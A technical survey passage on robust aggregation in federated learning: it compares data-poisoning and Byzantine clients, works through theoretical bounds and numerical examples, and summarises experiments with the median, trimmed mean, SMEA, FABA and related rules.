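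Arbitrary updates lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points even at a poisoned share of 1%. Poisoned images lowered it by at most 6 points at 20%, though they made training take several times as long. However, Adam did not fully protect against the attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer with it, and two of the attacks reduced that model's accuracy to chance when the poisoned share was high enough.

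Multi-Krum helped overall but was similarly vulnerable to both adversaries. When set to tolerate 10% bad updates, it kept over 90% of the Little Is Enough images at shares of 1% and 5%, but rejected almost all images from the other two attacks. At a 5% share, the Little Is Enough images reduced accuracy drastically, and the unrestricted version of the attack reduced it to 15%.

Bouaziz and colleagues also compared attacks using images with unlimited pixel values, images with valid pixel values, and images very close to real photographs. The attack became weaker as the restriction tightened.

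The attacker in this study knows the current model and makes new images for it in every round, which a client with a fixed dataset can't do. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now. They chose it to give both adversaries the same number of chances to intervene, so that any difference in results comes from the restriction to data. The experiment therefore shows what data can do to a network when the attacker keeps adapting the data, but not whether a single dataset chosen before training could do the same.

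El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restrict the attacker further. It can change only labels, not images, but it sees the current model and chooses again in every round which labels to change. In tests with a two-layer network on digits and on CIFAR-10, the damage approached that of Little Is Enough updates, even when the server used the median or the trimmed mean. The comparison somewhat favours the label attack because it equates the share of changed labels with the share of Byzantine clients. An attacker who changes half the labels it controls needs access to twice as much data as that share suggests. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi find that, for the same number of changed labels, choosing from a larger pool often does more harm.

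### A checklist for a particular system

The table lists factors to consider when judging how much less a contaminated client can do than a Byzantine one. It includes a range check in the client's software because a contaminated client runs that software as instructed, whereas a Byzantine client can bypass it.

| Property | Closer to arbitrary updates | Further from arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
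| Bounded features | Features and outcomes can take any value, so in linear regression one record can yield any gradient | Recorded values have firm limits and the loss turns these into a limit on the gradient, as in softmax regression |
| Checked inputs | Nobody checks the records, or the check looks at one record at a time and many mild ones can pass | The software also looks for repeated records and for groups with an unusual spread |
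| Data fixed before training | The client can change its records after seeing the current model | The client commits to its records before the first round. This stops adaptive attacks, but in convex problems a fixed dataset may still match an attack whose updates converge |
| Convexity | The loss is convex and enough data determine the parameters, as in regression or a retrained last layer | The clients train a whole deep network. No theorem guarantees equivalence, but adaptive data can still do severe damage |
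| Number of points per client | The system sums losses or weights clients by record count, without a cap | Every client has the same weight, or the server caps the number of records that count |

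## Comparing the guarantees against the two adversaries

Robust aggregation limits the damage that either adversary can do. Let R(θ) be the clean clients' average expected loss and R̂(θ) their average loss on the records they hold. If training returns θ̂, two errors count:

- The optimisation error, R̂(θ̂) − min R̂, is the loss that a better fit to the clean clients' records would have avoided.
- The generalisation error, R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂), is the extra loss on new data.

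On average, R(θ̂) exceeds its minimum by no more than their sum. Least-squares regression has little generalisation error when records far outnumber coefficients. With d coefficients, N records, noise of variance 1 and no contamination, this error is about d/N, or 0.006 for 50 coefficients and 8,000 records.

### Fit to the clean clients' data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that Byzantine-robust methods are already optimal against data poisoning. Against contaminated clients, no method can guarantee an optimisation error below the order of

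(f/M) × ζ²/μ,

and robust aggregation achieves this order even against Byzantine clients. Here ζ² limits the average squared distance between a clean client's gradient and the clean average. The constant μ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss. Strongly convex losses satisfy this condition, as do some non-convex ones.

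The lower limit follows from the two-worlds argument for ten clients, eight with minimisers at 2 and two with minimisers at 3. The right answer is 2 if the pair at 3 is contaminated (the first world) and 2.25 if it is clean (the second world). Any answer is at least 0.125 from one of these values, so with losses ½(θ − θ_m)², for which μ = 1, no method can guarantee an excess loss below ½ × 0.125², or about 0.008. In general, this construction gives a lower limit of f/(8(M − 2f)) × ζ² on the excess loss, where ζ² is the variance of the clean minimisers in the second world.

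The upper limit depends on the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, for any M − f updates, the squared distance between its output and their average is at most κ times their variance in the direction in which they vary most. When training settles, the rule's output is zero, so the clean clients' average gradient has squared length at most κζ². By the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the excess loss is then at most κζ²/(2μ). This limit holds however the other f clients produced their updates, so it covers Byzantine clients too.

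No rule can have κ below f/(M − 2f), which is ⅓ in the ten-client example. A rule that reached this value would guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.031, four times the unavoidable minimum. "Optimal" therefore means that a defence designed only for corrupted data could improve the worst case by at most a constant factor. The result covers attackers who want to make the model worse in general, but not targeted attacks. It also assumes that the attacker can choose whole datasets, so a better guarantee may exist if only the labels can be wrong.

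The heterogeneity condition is restrictive because ζ² must bound the differences between gradients at every θ. The low-dose and high-dose hospitals have expected gradients 0.25(θ − 2) and 4(θ − 2), which differ by 3.75|θ − 2|, so no finite ζ² works unless θ stays in a bounded range. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that the usual heterogeneity model excludes even least-squares regression. Restricting θ makes ζ² finite, but the guarantee is pessimistic because both gradients are zero at the shared target of 2.

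### Wholly and partly corrupted datasets

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* also considers an attacker who can corrupt the whole dataset on some clients and only a fraction of the records on the others. Byzantine-robust schemes are optimal against both kinds of corruption. Wholly corruptible datasets are more harmful than partly corruptible ones when the clients' data are heterogeneous.

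Without heterogeneity, the order can reverse, because the median across ten hospitals withstands one hospital with reversed signs but not the same number of reversed records spread over all ten. Minimising absolute instead of squared error reduces the influence of each scattered record. But if a tenth of the records are reversed and doses and noise are normally distributed, the estimated slope still converges to about 1.89 instead of 2.

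If patients respond differently at different hospitals, a hospital whose records are all corrupted can look like a clean one with unusual patients. Scattered errors are harder to mistake for real differences between hospitals, because most of each hospital's records are still good and show how its own patients respond.

### Sensitivity to one record

In experiments, test results had repeatedly been worse under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, although the theoretical guarantees for the optimisation error were similar. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), the final version of their 2025 preprint, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues look for an explanation in the generalisation error. They use uniform stability, which measures how much one clean record can affect the trained model.

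Take two versions, S and S′, of the clean clients' data that differ in one record. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every possible record z,

E[ℓ(θ̂(S); z) − ℓ(θ̂(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where θ̂(S) is the model trained on S and the expectation is over any randomness in training. The average generalisation error is then at most ε. To see why, replace one record with a new one from the same client and retrain. The original model has never seen the new record, so its loss there is a fair test, while the retrained model has had the chance to fit it. If the two losses always differ by at most ε, seeing a record lowers the loss on it by at most ε.

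Boudou and colleagues focus on an aggregation rule called SMEA, short for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. For every set of M − f updates, the server computes the variance in the direction where that set varies most. It then averages the set for which this variance is smallest. With one parameter, this is the set with the smallest variance. If ten hospitals start from θ = 0 and f = 1, SMEA drops the tenth hospital's +2 and averages the other nine updates. Trying every set is feasible for 15 clients with f = 7, which gives 6,435 sets, but not for 100 clients with f = 20, which gives more than 10²⁰.

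Selecting a set can make training sensitive to a single record. Suppose three clients hold ten records each, every record is a number z between −1 and 1, and the loss is zθ, so the gradient is always z. Client 1 holds only zeros, client 2 holds only −1s, and client 3 is contaminated and holds only 0.95s. With f = 1, SMEA averages the closest pair:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | SMEA's output |
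|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| One of client 1's records becomes −1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.55 |
| Original data, client 3 Byzantine | 0 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Changed data, client 3 Byzantine | −0.1 | −1 | −1.89 | −1.445 |

With contaminated data, one changed record moves the output by 1.025, compared with 0.033 for the mean. A Byzantine client can move the output by 1.94 because it sees client 1's update and reacts to it. It also sends −1.89, a gradient that no allowed record could produce.

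### Why real gradients limit the damage

Let C be the greatest length of any record's gradient, η the learning rate and T the number of rounds. For convex, smooth losses and a small enough learning rate, Boudou and colleagues prove these upper bounds on ε:

- Under data poisoning with SMEA: 2ηC²T × [f/(M − f) + 1/((M − f)n)].
- Under Byzantine attack with any robust rule: 2ηC²T × [√κ + 1/((M − f)n)].

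The term 1/((M − f)n) is the direct effect of the changed record and would remain even if every client were clean. The other term is the added instability.

The proofs compare two training runs, one on S and one on S′, and measure how far apart their parameters get. In the blood-pressure regression, if the runs have reached θ and θ′, a step using only the tenth hospital's gradient, θ + 2, changes the distance between them from |θ − θ′| to (1 − η)|θ − θ′|, because the hospital's wrong records move both runs towards the same point. Convexity ensures that the gradient does not decrease as θ increases, and smoothness keeps a small step from overshooting. A Byzantine client's updates need not meet either condition, so it can raise the parameter in one run and lower it in the other.

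In each round, SMEA selects M − f clients in each run. The two selections share at least M − 2f clients, so each includes at most f clients that the other does not. Under data poisoning, the shared clients' gradients can increase the distance between the runs only through the changed record. The remaining clients' gradients have norm at most C, so they add at most 2ηCf/(M − f) to the distance in each round, which gives the bound above.

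This argument fails against Byzantine clients even when both runs select them. Boudou and colleagues instead compare each run with a step along the clean clients' average gradient, and each comparison can add as much as η√κC.

If the clients are contaminated, the plain mean avoids the added instability because it includes every client in both runs, but its optimisation error can be unbounded. The mean's stability depends on a property of smooth convex gradients. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust rule that preserves this property, and they leave open whether one exists.

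### How large the gap is

A matching lower bound shows that the order f/(M − f) is unavoidable for SMEA under data poisoning with convex losses. Under Byzantine attack, Boudou and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(f/(M − 2f)). Their theorem requires at least a third of the clients to be Byzantine, a condition the abstract omits.

For SMEA, √κ is at most 2√(f/(M − f)) × (1 + f/(M − 2f)). The table gives the added instability for 15 clients, omitting the common factor 2ηC²T. The middle column comes from the explicit attacks in the proofs.

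| f | Data poisoning, upper bound | Byzantine, damage by a known attack | Byzantine, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 1.16 | about 15 |

The upper bound on the harm from Byzantine clients is about 6 times the data-poisoning bound at f = 5 and 17 times at f = 7. The attacks in the proofs exceed the data-poisoning bound by only 50% and 33%, respectively. Better attacks exist, so the true ratio of harm lies in between.

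The gap becomes arbitrarily large only as the corrupted share approaches one half. With 999 clients and f = 499, the known attack reaches 6.1, while data poisoning cannot exceed 1.0. At a fixed share between a third and a half, both quantities stay bounded as M grows, so they differ by a constant factor. Below a third, the known attack does damage of order f/(M − 2f), again within a constant factor of data poisoning. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that no attack on gradient descent with SMEA does damage of a higher order in that range.

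The comparison is weaker for other losses. With strong convexity, the bounds no longer grow with the number of rounds. However, the upper bound for data poisoning becomes f/(M − 2f), while the lower bound stays at f/(M − f). At M = 15 and f = 7, these are 7 and 0.875. For non-convex losses, which include those of most neural networks, Boudou and colleagues give only upper bounds. These are better under data poisoning, but they do not prove that a gap exists.

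### The 15-client experiment

To test the theory, Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 clients and five iterations, with f from 1 to 7. Under data poisoning, the measured generalisation error closely matched the upper bound, which rises from about 0.03 at f = 1 to 0.31 at f = 7 in this setting. The Byzantine attack caused substantially more error, even with fewer than five Byzantine clients.

The setting is about as artificial as the three-client example. The loss is again zθ, which has no minimum if θ is unrestricted, so there is no correct model to learn. Each client holds one record. All but one of the clean clients always hold the same value, and the other holds 0 or −1 with equal probability. The Byzantine clients see which value it holds and push θ up or down accordingly. Boudou and colleagues chose this problem because its generalisation error is exactly ε/(4(M − f)), so any difference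 in stability appears directly in the error. The simulation confirms the calculation, but we can't tell from it how large the gap would be for a real model.

The proof that Byzantine attacks cause more generalisation error also uses one record per client. In the blood-pressure regression, the clean clients' average loss is

R̂(θ) = ½(aθ² − 2bθ + c),

where a, b and c are the averages of x², xy and y² over their records. As n grows, these three averages converge to their expected values, so R̂(θ) converges to R(θ) throughout any bounded range of θ. Neither adversary can then create a lasting generalisation error by choosing where in that range training ends. The added instability in the table does not shrink with n, so it can greatly overstate the generalisation error when there are few parameters and many records.

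### Why the results do not contradict each other

| Result | What it compares | Clean clients' data | Aggregation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | which models an attacker can reach | fixed | not robust | equivalent under certain conditions |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2026 | worst-case excess loss | new records each round | robust | same order |
| Boudou and colleagues | sensitivity to one record, and generalisation error | fixed | robust | Byzantine clients can do more harm |

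The 2026 optimality paper assumes that clean clients draw new records in every round, so training never reuses a record. The model has no fixed training set to overfit, and the paper can therefore study expected loss directly. With a fixed dataset, the same records influence every round, and an adversary can amplify their effect.

Restricting corrupted clients to real gradients also does not improve the order of the optimisation error. The analysis of this error bounds the distance between the server's step and the clean clients' average gradient, and the worst corrupted dataset can make that distance as large, up to a constant factor, as a Byzantine client can. Stability depends on how much the step changes when one record changes, and fixed data and real gradients help limit that change.

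The earlier experiments do not separate the two effects. Test accuracy combines optimisation and generalisation error. A weak poisoning attack, such as simple label flipping, can also make the gap between the adversaries look larger than it is.

### Choosing which adversary to plan for

For hospitals with many records and a small regression model, the optimisation error matters more. The 2026 optimality result supports using a Byzantine-robust rule even if every client follows the protocol, unless the data can be corrupted only in limited ways. Requiring clients to prove that they trained correctly would not improve the order of the worst-case fit.

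Such proofs are more useful when a large model trains repeatedly on small datasets and nearly half the clients could be hostile. They limit a Byzantine client to contaminating its data, which improves the stability guarantee. If the proofs require too many resources, Boudou and colleagues suggest studying rules that cap the length of the server's step. In the three-client example, a cap of 1 would reduce the Byzantine client's effect from 1.94 to about 1.5. No one has yet proved how much capping improves stability in general.

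Yang, Shi and Li prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that protection against Byzantine clients conflicts with accuracy when every client is honest. Suppose ten hospitals are all clean and have equally varied doses, but eight have their minimiser at 2 and two have theirs at 3. The average is 2.2, but SMEA with f = 2 discards the two unusual hospitals and returns 2. Setting f higher than the threat requires can therefore reduce accuracy even if no client is corrupted.

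Contaminated clients can also do more harm than Byzantine ones when there are more of them. In the 15-client table, five contaminated clients can add up to 0.5 to the instability, more than the 0.33 from the known attack by three Byzantine clients. A designer who expects a shared software fault at five hospitals, but at most three hostile hospitals, should therefore set f to five.

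## Choosing between the mean and a robust aggregation rule

A robust rule can reduce accuracy when every client is clean, so it is worth using only if it removes more error than it adds. It usually does when the clean clients share a target parameter. When their target parameters differ and the corruption is limited, the plain mean can be more accurate.

### The median of 100 client averages

Suppose 100 clients are estimating the population mean of a normally distributed quantity with variance 1. Each client has n = 100 records, but 20 of the clients use an instrument that reads 2 units too high. Each client sends the average of its records to the server, which combines the 100 averages.

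The mean of the averages is too high by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, as the bias formula for plain averaging predicts. All 20 contaminated averages lie above the 80 clean ones, so the median of all 100 is roughly the 50th smallest clean average, which is at the 62.5th percentile of the clean averages. In a normal distribution, this percentile is 0.32 standard deviations above the centre. The clean averages have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the median is too high by only about 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.032.

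| Rule | Bias, n = 100 | Standard error, n = 100 | Bias, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.0032 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.0042 |
| Oracle estimator | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |

With more records per client, the clean averages move closer together, and the median's bias shrinks with their spread. The trimmed mean behaves similarly. It removes all 20 contaminated averages, but it also removes the 20 lowest clean ones, so the mean of the rest is slightly too high. The trimmed mean also depends on a good guess of ϱ. If the guess is only 10 contaminated clients and the server trims 10 values from each end, the bias is about 0.26.

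The median is consistent here as n grows, but its bias stays at about 2.2 times its standard error. A nominal 95% confidence interval that ignores the bias would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. Adding clients lowers this coverage further. With 10,000 clients of 100 records each, the standard error falls to 0.0014 while the bias stays at 0.032.

When the corruption is small, the median is only slightly less biased than the mean. If the faulty instruments read only 0.1 too high, the mean's bias is 0.02 and the median's is 0.018. But the median has a higher variance, so the two have about the same mean squared error. If no client is contaminated, the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's.

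### General rates, and two weaknesses of the median

Yin and colleagues proved the general result for gradient descent in which the server takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the clients' gradients. They assume that all clean clients draw from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, the error of the trimmed mean is of order

ϱ/√n + 1/√(Mn),

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The first term is the sampling error of a single client multiplied by the contamination fraction. The second is the usual sampling error with N = Mn records. No method can achieve a smaller order against Byzantine clients. The trimmed mean reaches it if β is at least ϱ but not many times larger.

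The median can be computed without knowing ϱ, but its error bound has an extra term of order 1/n, which comes from skewed data. Suppose the records follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which small values are common and a few are large. The median of a client's average is then about 1 − 1/(3n), so the median across clients is too low even if every client is clean. For a million phones with 50 records each, this bias is about 0.0067, nearly 40 times the median's standard error. Hospitals with thousands of records each can ignore it. Yin and colleagues find the median optimal when n is at least of the order of M.

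The median can also be used with one round of communication, in which each client fits the whole model and the server takes the median of the fitted parameters. For quadratic losses, this has the same error rate as gradient descent with the median.

Their theory is about Byzantine clients, but their main experiment used contaminated ones. They split handwritten digits at random among 40 clients and relabelled every digit b as 9 − b on two of them, which then computed their gradients correctly from the altered data. With the mean, this corruption reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy under the same corruption was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, so either robust rule recovered most of the 11-point loss.

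The error of both coordinate-wise rules also grows with the number of parameters, d. If the 20 faulty clients shift all d parameters, the median has a bias of 0.032 in each, so the total error is 0.032√d. That is 0.23 for 50 parameters and 3.2 for 10,000. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under the weaker assumption that the variance of the gradients is bounded in every direction. The coordinate-wise rules then have an error of order √(ϱd), while the paper's proposed estimators achieve √ϱ. Under the stronger assumptions of Yin and colleagues, the error depends on ϱ instead of √ϱ, which is better when few clients are contaminated.

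### The smallest error that any method can guarantee

Ng and colleagues calculate the best possible squared error when each client is contaminated with probability ε and then holds an arbitrary dataset. For normal data with variance 1 and no privacy noise, it is of the order of the larger of

1/(Mn) and ε²/n,

up to logarithmic factors. Under Huber's original model, which scatters the bad records over all clients, the second term is ε² and more records do not reduce it.

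Their lower bound uses two populations that contamination can make indistinguishable. In the example with n = 100, one population could have mean 0 and the other 0.064. The distributions of a clean client's average then overlap in all but a quarter of their probability. With ε = 0.2, there is on average one contaminated client for every four clean ones, which is just enough to fill in the missing quarter in both cases. The data then have the same distribution either way, so any estimate is off by at least 0.032 in one of the two cases. This equals the median's bias, and no method can guarantee a smaller error, however many clients join.

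A server could still do better in this example by dropping the contaminated averages, which would leave the oracle estimator. They lie near 2, about 20 standard deviations from the clean ones, with nothing in between. The worst case requires contaminated averages that are only slightly wrong. The next section describes a method that uses gaps like the one in this example to give suspicious clients less weight.

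With few clients, there is also a risk that half or more of them are contaminated, which adds a term of order ε^⌈M/2⌉ to the lower bound. For ten hospitals and ε = 0.1, this term is 0.00001, regardless of the number of records per hospital, n. The sampling term 1/(Mn) falls below that value at about 10,000 records per hospital, and more records then hardly improve the guarantee.

### Heavy tails

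For data with occasional extreme values, Ng and colleagues assume only that the average of |x − mean|^v is at most 1 for some v > 1. A smaller v allows heavier tails. The unavoidable squared error from contamination is then of the order of the larger of

ε²/n and (ε/n)^(2 − 2/v).

The second term comes from rare, large records. Suppose a clean record has probability ε/n of equalling (n/ε)^(1/v), the largest value the moment condition allows at that probability. About a share ε of clean clients then hold such a record. If the population has no such records, contaminated clients can produce the same pattern, so the server cannot tell whether the large records are genuine. Genuine ones change the population mean by (ε/n) × (n/ε)^(1/v) = (ε/n)^(1 − 1/v), and squaring this gives the second term.

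If v is above 2, the tail term is larger when ε is below about n^(1 − v/2), which is 0.1 for v = 3 and n = 100. If the data have only a finite variance (v = 2), the error is of order ε/n. In the example with 20% contamination, that is 0.002, five times the value for normal data.

### Privacy noise

The clients of Ng and colleagues also add random noise to what they send. Their standard is differential privacy: changing one record may change the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^α. A smaller α gives more privacy and requires more noise. For normal data the noise adds a third term, so that the squared error is of the order of the largest of

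1/(Mn), ε²/n and 1/(Mn²α²).

In the example, the three terms are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.000001/α². The third term, which comes from privacy, is negligible at α = 1 but becomes the largest once α falls below 0.05.

No term contains both ε and α, so protecting against contamination does not increase the accuracy lost to privacy, or vice versa. This depends on clients following the protocol. Ng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an attacker can alter messages after the noise has been added, and in that setting the two losses do interact.

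In their method, half the clients first vote on roughly where the mean lies, by dividing the possible range into bins and giving most support to the bins nearest their own averages. The other half then send their averages, cut off at a fixed distance from the winning bin, and the server takes the mean. One record changes these graded votes only slightly but could flip a yes-or-no vote, so graded votes need much less noise to conceal the record's effect. The method does not require knowing ε when the clients are alike.

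### When using fewer clients is optimal

When clients differ in size or privacy requirements, Ng and colleagues group similar clients and calculate the three terms for each group. The best possible error for the whole federation equals that of its best group, up to logarithmic factors.

Their illustration has two groups. With numbers chosen here to fit its conditions, suppose 1,000 clinics have 100 records each and 100 million phones have one record each, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01 throughout:

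| Group | Sampling | Privacy | Contamination | Largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Phones | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Using the clinics alone is optimal, even though they hold only 0.1% of the records. Each clinic's average is precise enough that a faulty one stands out, but a single phone's record varies so much that a moderate error looks normal. Adding more phones would not help, because the contamination term does not depend on how many there are.

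The group with the smallest error can change with the threat. Without contamination, the phones would be better, with an error of order 0.0001. Without privacy noise, the clinics would also reach 0.0001. With both contamination and privacy noise, the best error is 0.001, ten times as large, so it can no longer be split into a part due to contamination and a part due to privacy noise.

The choice of group depends on ε, which is usually unknown, so Ng and colleagues try ε = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each value yields an interval for the mean, and smaller values yield narrower intervals. The method keeps trying smaller values as long as all the intervals so far share a point. It queries each client at most once, so the search does not weaken privacy. These results are about estimating a single mean, and Ng and colleagues leave regression to future work.

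### When clean clients disagree

All the guarantees so far assume that clean clients draw from the same population. Suppose instead that the drug really works differently in different hospitals. Six clean hospitals have their minimiser at 2 and three have it at 3, so their average is 2.33. Doses vary equally everywhere, and the tenth hospital's records are corrupted. The table shows how far each rule ends up from 2.33:

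| Minimiser of the tenth hospital | Error of the mean | Error of the trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| −20 | 2.23 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The median ignores the three clean hospitals at 3, and the trimmed mean discards one of them. Recruiting more patients at the hospitals does not remove either error. The mean is the best of the three rules in the first row, where the corruption is mild (for example, a gauge that turns a true 3 into a 2), and the worst in the other two rows.

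Peng and colleagues develop a theory of this comparison. Let A be the largest distance, over all θ, between a contaminated client's gradient and the average clean gradient, and let ξ be the largest such distance for a clean client. In the hospital example, ξ is 0.67 and A is 0.33, 4.33 or 22.33.

The mean of all M gradients differs from the average clean gradient by ϱ times the average deviation of the contaminated ones, so by at most ϱA. For a robust rule, this difference is at most cξ, where the coefficient c depends on the rule and on ϱ. Peng and colleagues prove that c is at least the smaller of ϱ/(1 − 2ϱ) and 1, so c is always more than ϱ. The mean therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule if A is no larger than ξ.

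With ϱ = 0.1, the smallest possible c is 0.125. The trimmed mean reaches this value in the hospital example, since 0.125 × 0.67 = 0.08. It does better than the mean only when A exceeds 0.83, so the mean can be the better choice even if the corruption is slightly larger than the differences between clean clients.

### Error bounds for four rules

Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the average clean gradient, averaged over the training rounds. It is zero at the minimiser of the clean clients' average loss. After many rounds, the error of the mean is of order ϱ²A². They compare this with three robust rules:

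- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean.
- Centred clipping, which starts from a reference vector, shortens every update that lies too far from it and averages the results.
- FABA, which removes the update farthest from the average, recalculates the average and repeats this f times.

The next table covers the case where A and ξ are of the same order. Its last two columns give the values as multiples of ξ², without constants.

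| Rule | Order of the error | ϱ = 0.1 | ϱ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ϱ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | ϱ²ξ²/(1 − 2ϱ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | ϱξ² | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| FABA | ϱ²ξ²/(1 − 3ϱ)² | 0.020 | no guarantee |

At 10% contamination, the mean, the trimmed mean and FABA are close. At 40%, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times the mean's, and FABA has no guarantee because ϱ exceeds one third.

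Peng and colleagues also show that, without information about which clients are clean, no method can guarantee an error below ϱ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A is at most ξ, the mean is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. That factor is large, since the upper bound for the mean, 15ϱ²A², is 120 times the lower bound.

The omitted constants also matter for the robust rules. For ten clients, one of them contaminated, and a model with at least nine parameters, the proven values of c² are about 0.08 for FABA, 1.3 for the trimmed mean and 2.4 for centred clipping. A value above 1 guarantees less than copying a single clean client would. The table therefore ranks the rules by the bounds Peng and colleagues could prove, and the rules may perform quite differently from what those bounds suggest.

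### Large differences with and without a shared target

The mean's advantage requires a limit on A, which exists for false labels in softmax regression but not for unlimited outcomes in linear regression.

It also requires ξ to be about as large as A. Peng and colleagues prove a loose version of this for softmax regression with non-negative features of similar size, if each clean client holds a single class and no two share one. With ten classes and nine clean clients, their bounds allow A to be nearly eight times ξ, whereas the mean has the better guarantee only when A is at most 1.25ξ. However, A and ξ were close in all their one-class experiments.

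One-class clients are difficult for robust rules because each holds information that no other client has. The coordinate-wise median can discard all of this information, as it did for the three vectors whose median was (0, 0, 0). The mean of those vectors keeps a third of each client's contribution.

A large ξ does not always count against robust rules, because ξ covers disagreement among clean clients at every θ, while in practice their disagreement near the solution is what matters. Clean hospitals with different doses still agree at the shared target of θ = 2. If the tenth hospital reverses the sign of y, the median of the gradients is zero at θ = 2, apart from sampling noise, so training with the median settles there, but training with the mean does not.

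### One poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten clients, one of which had false labels. They also included LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. The results for softmax regression on handwritten digits depended on how they divided the data:

- With digits divided at random, every robust rule came close to training without corruption. The mean was clearly the worst.
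- With moderately uneven shares of each digit, FABA and LFighter were best.
- With one digit per client, every rule lost accuracy, and the mean was best.

Some of the loss in the third case was unavoidable. With ten digits and ten clients, the poisoned client holds every training image of its digit. Even the oracle estimator would have no training images of that digit, so it would misclassify about a tenth of the test images.

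With neural networks and one class per client, the mean was again best and the trimmed mean failed. But with data divided at random, the mean did about as well as the robust rules. Peng and colleagues also tried two and three poisoned clients out of ten, and the mean generally stayed ahead with one class per client.

A more detailed experiment varied both the unevenness of the data and the share of the poisoned client's labels that were wrong. The model was a two-layer network for digits. A smaller concentration parameter means more uneven data. The table gives a selection of the test accuracies in per cent:

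| Concentration | Wrong labels | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
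| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The case for the mean is weaker here than the paper's title suggests. At a concentration of 0.1, the data are quite uneven, yet FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when all the poisoned client's labels are wrong. At 0.03, LFighter still beats it by 11 points. The mean is best at every share of wrong labels only when the concentration is 0.01.

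The mean does well when the corruption is partial. With 60% of the labels wrong and a concentration of 0.03, it beats LFighter by 9 points. A client whose labels are all wrong probably stands out more, which helps a method like LFighter that looks for a separate group. At a concentration of 0.01, the robust rules lose between 3 and 14 points even when no client is contaminated.

### Networks without a server

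In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to clients that exchange parameters with their neighbours. Each client combines its own parameters with those it receives, using either a robust rule or a weighted mean.

A robust rule's worst-case error depends on the local contamination fraction. Let ϱ_max be the largest share of contaminated clients in any clean client's neighbourhood, which includes the client itself. When A and ξ are of the same order, the best robust rules of the kind studied have a worst-case error of order ϱ_max²ξ². The weighted mean has an error of order ϱ²ξ², where ϱ is the contamination fraction of the whole network, and its long-run error does not depend on which clients are connected.

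This independence requires balanced weights, meaning that the weights each client assigns add up to 1 and so do the weights it receives. The experiments use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which gives a connection less weight if either client has many neighbours. In a ten-hospital network with one hub, every connection gets a weight of 1/10. The hub's data then count for a tenth of the total, compared with half in the earlier hub network. If the hub is the hospital with the reversed sign and the learning rate is small, the shared estimate is close to 1.6 instead of 0.

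The experiments again had ten clients, one with flipped labels. They used softmax regression on digits and a larger network, ResNet18, on photographs in 100 classes. Three connection patterns tested different weaknesses of robust rules:

| Pattern | Difficulty for robust rules | Result when clients hold different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-castle graph | ϱ_max is 1/9, slightly above ϱ = 1/10 | weighted mean among the best |
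| Line | the poisoned client separates the clean ones into two parts | weighted mean best |
| Fan | the poisoned client is connected to all nine clean ones, which form a line, so ϱ_max = 1/3 | weighted mean best |

In the two-castle graph, the theory predicts a small advantage, because (1/9)² is 23% more than (1/10)². In the fan, (1/3)² is about 11 times (1/10)². The upper bounds for robust rules require well-connected clean clients, so they do not apply to the line or the fan.

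When each client's data were a random sample, the robust rules did as well as the weighted mean or better, even in the fan network. A client with representative data can learn most of what it needs alone, so a poor network matters mainly when the clients' data differ.

### A rule for choosing

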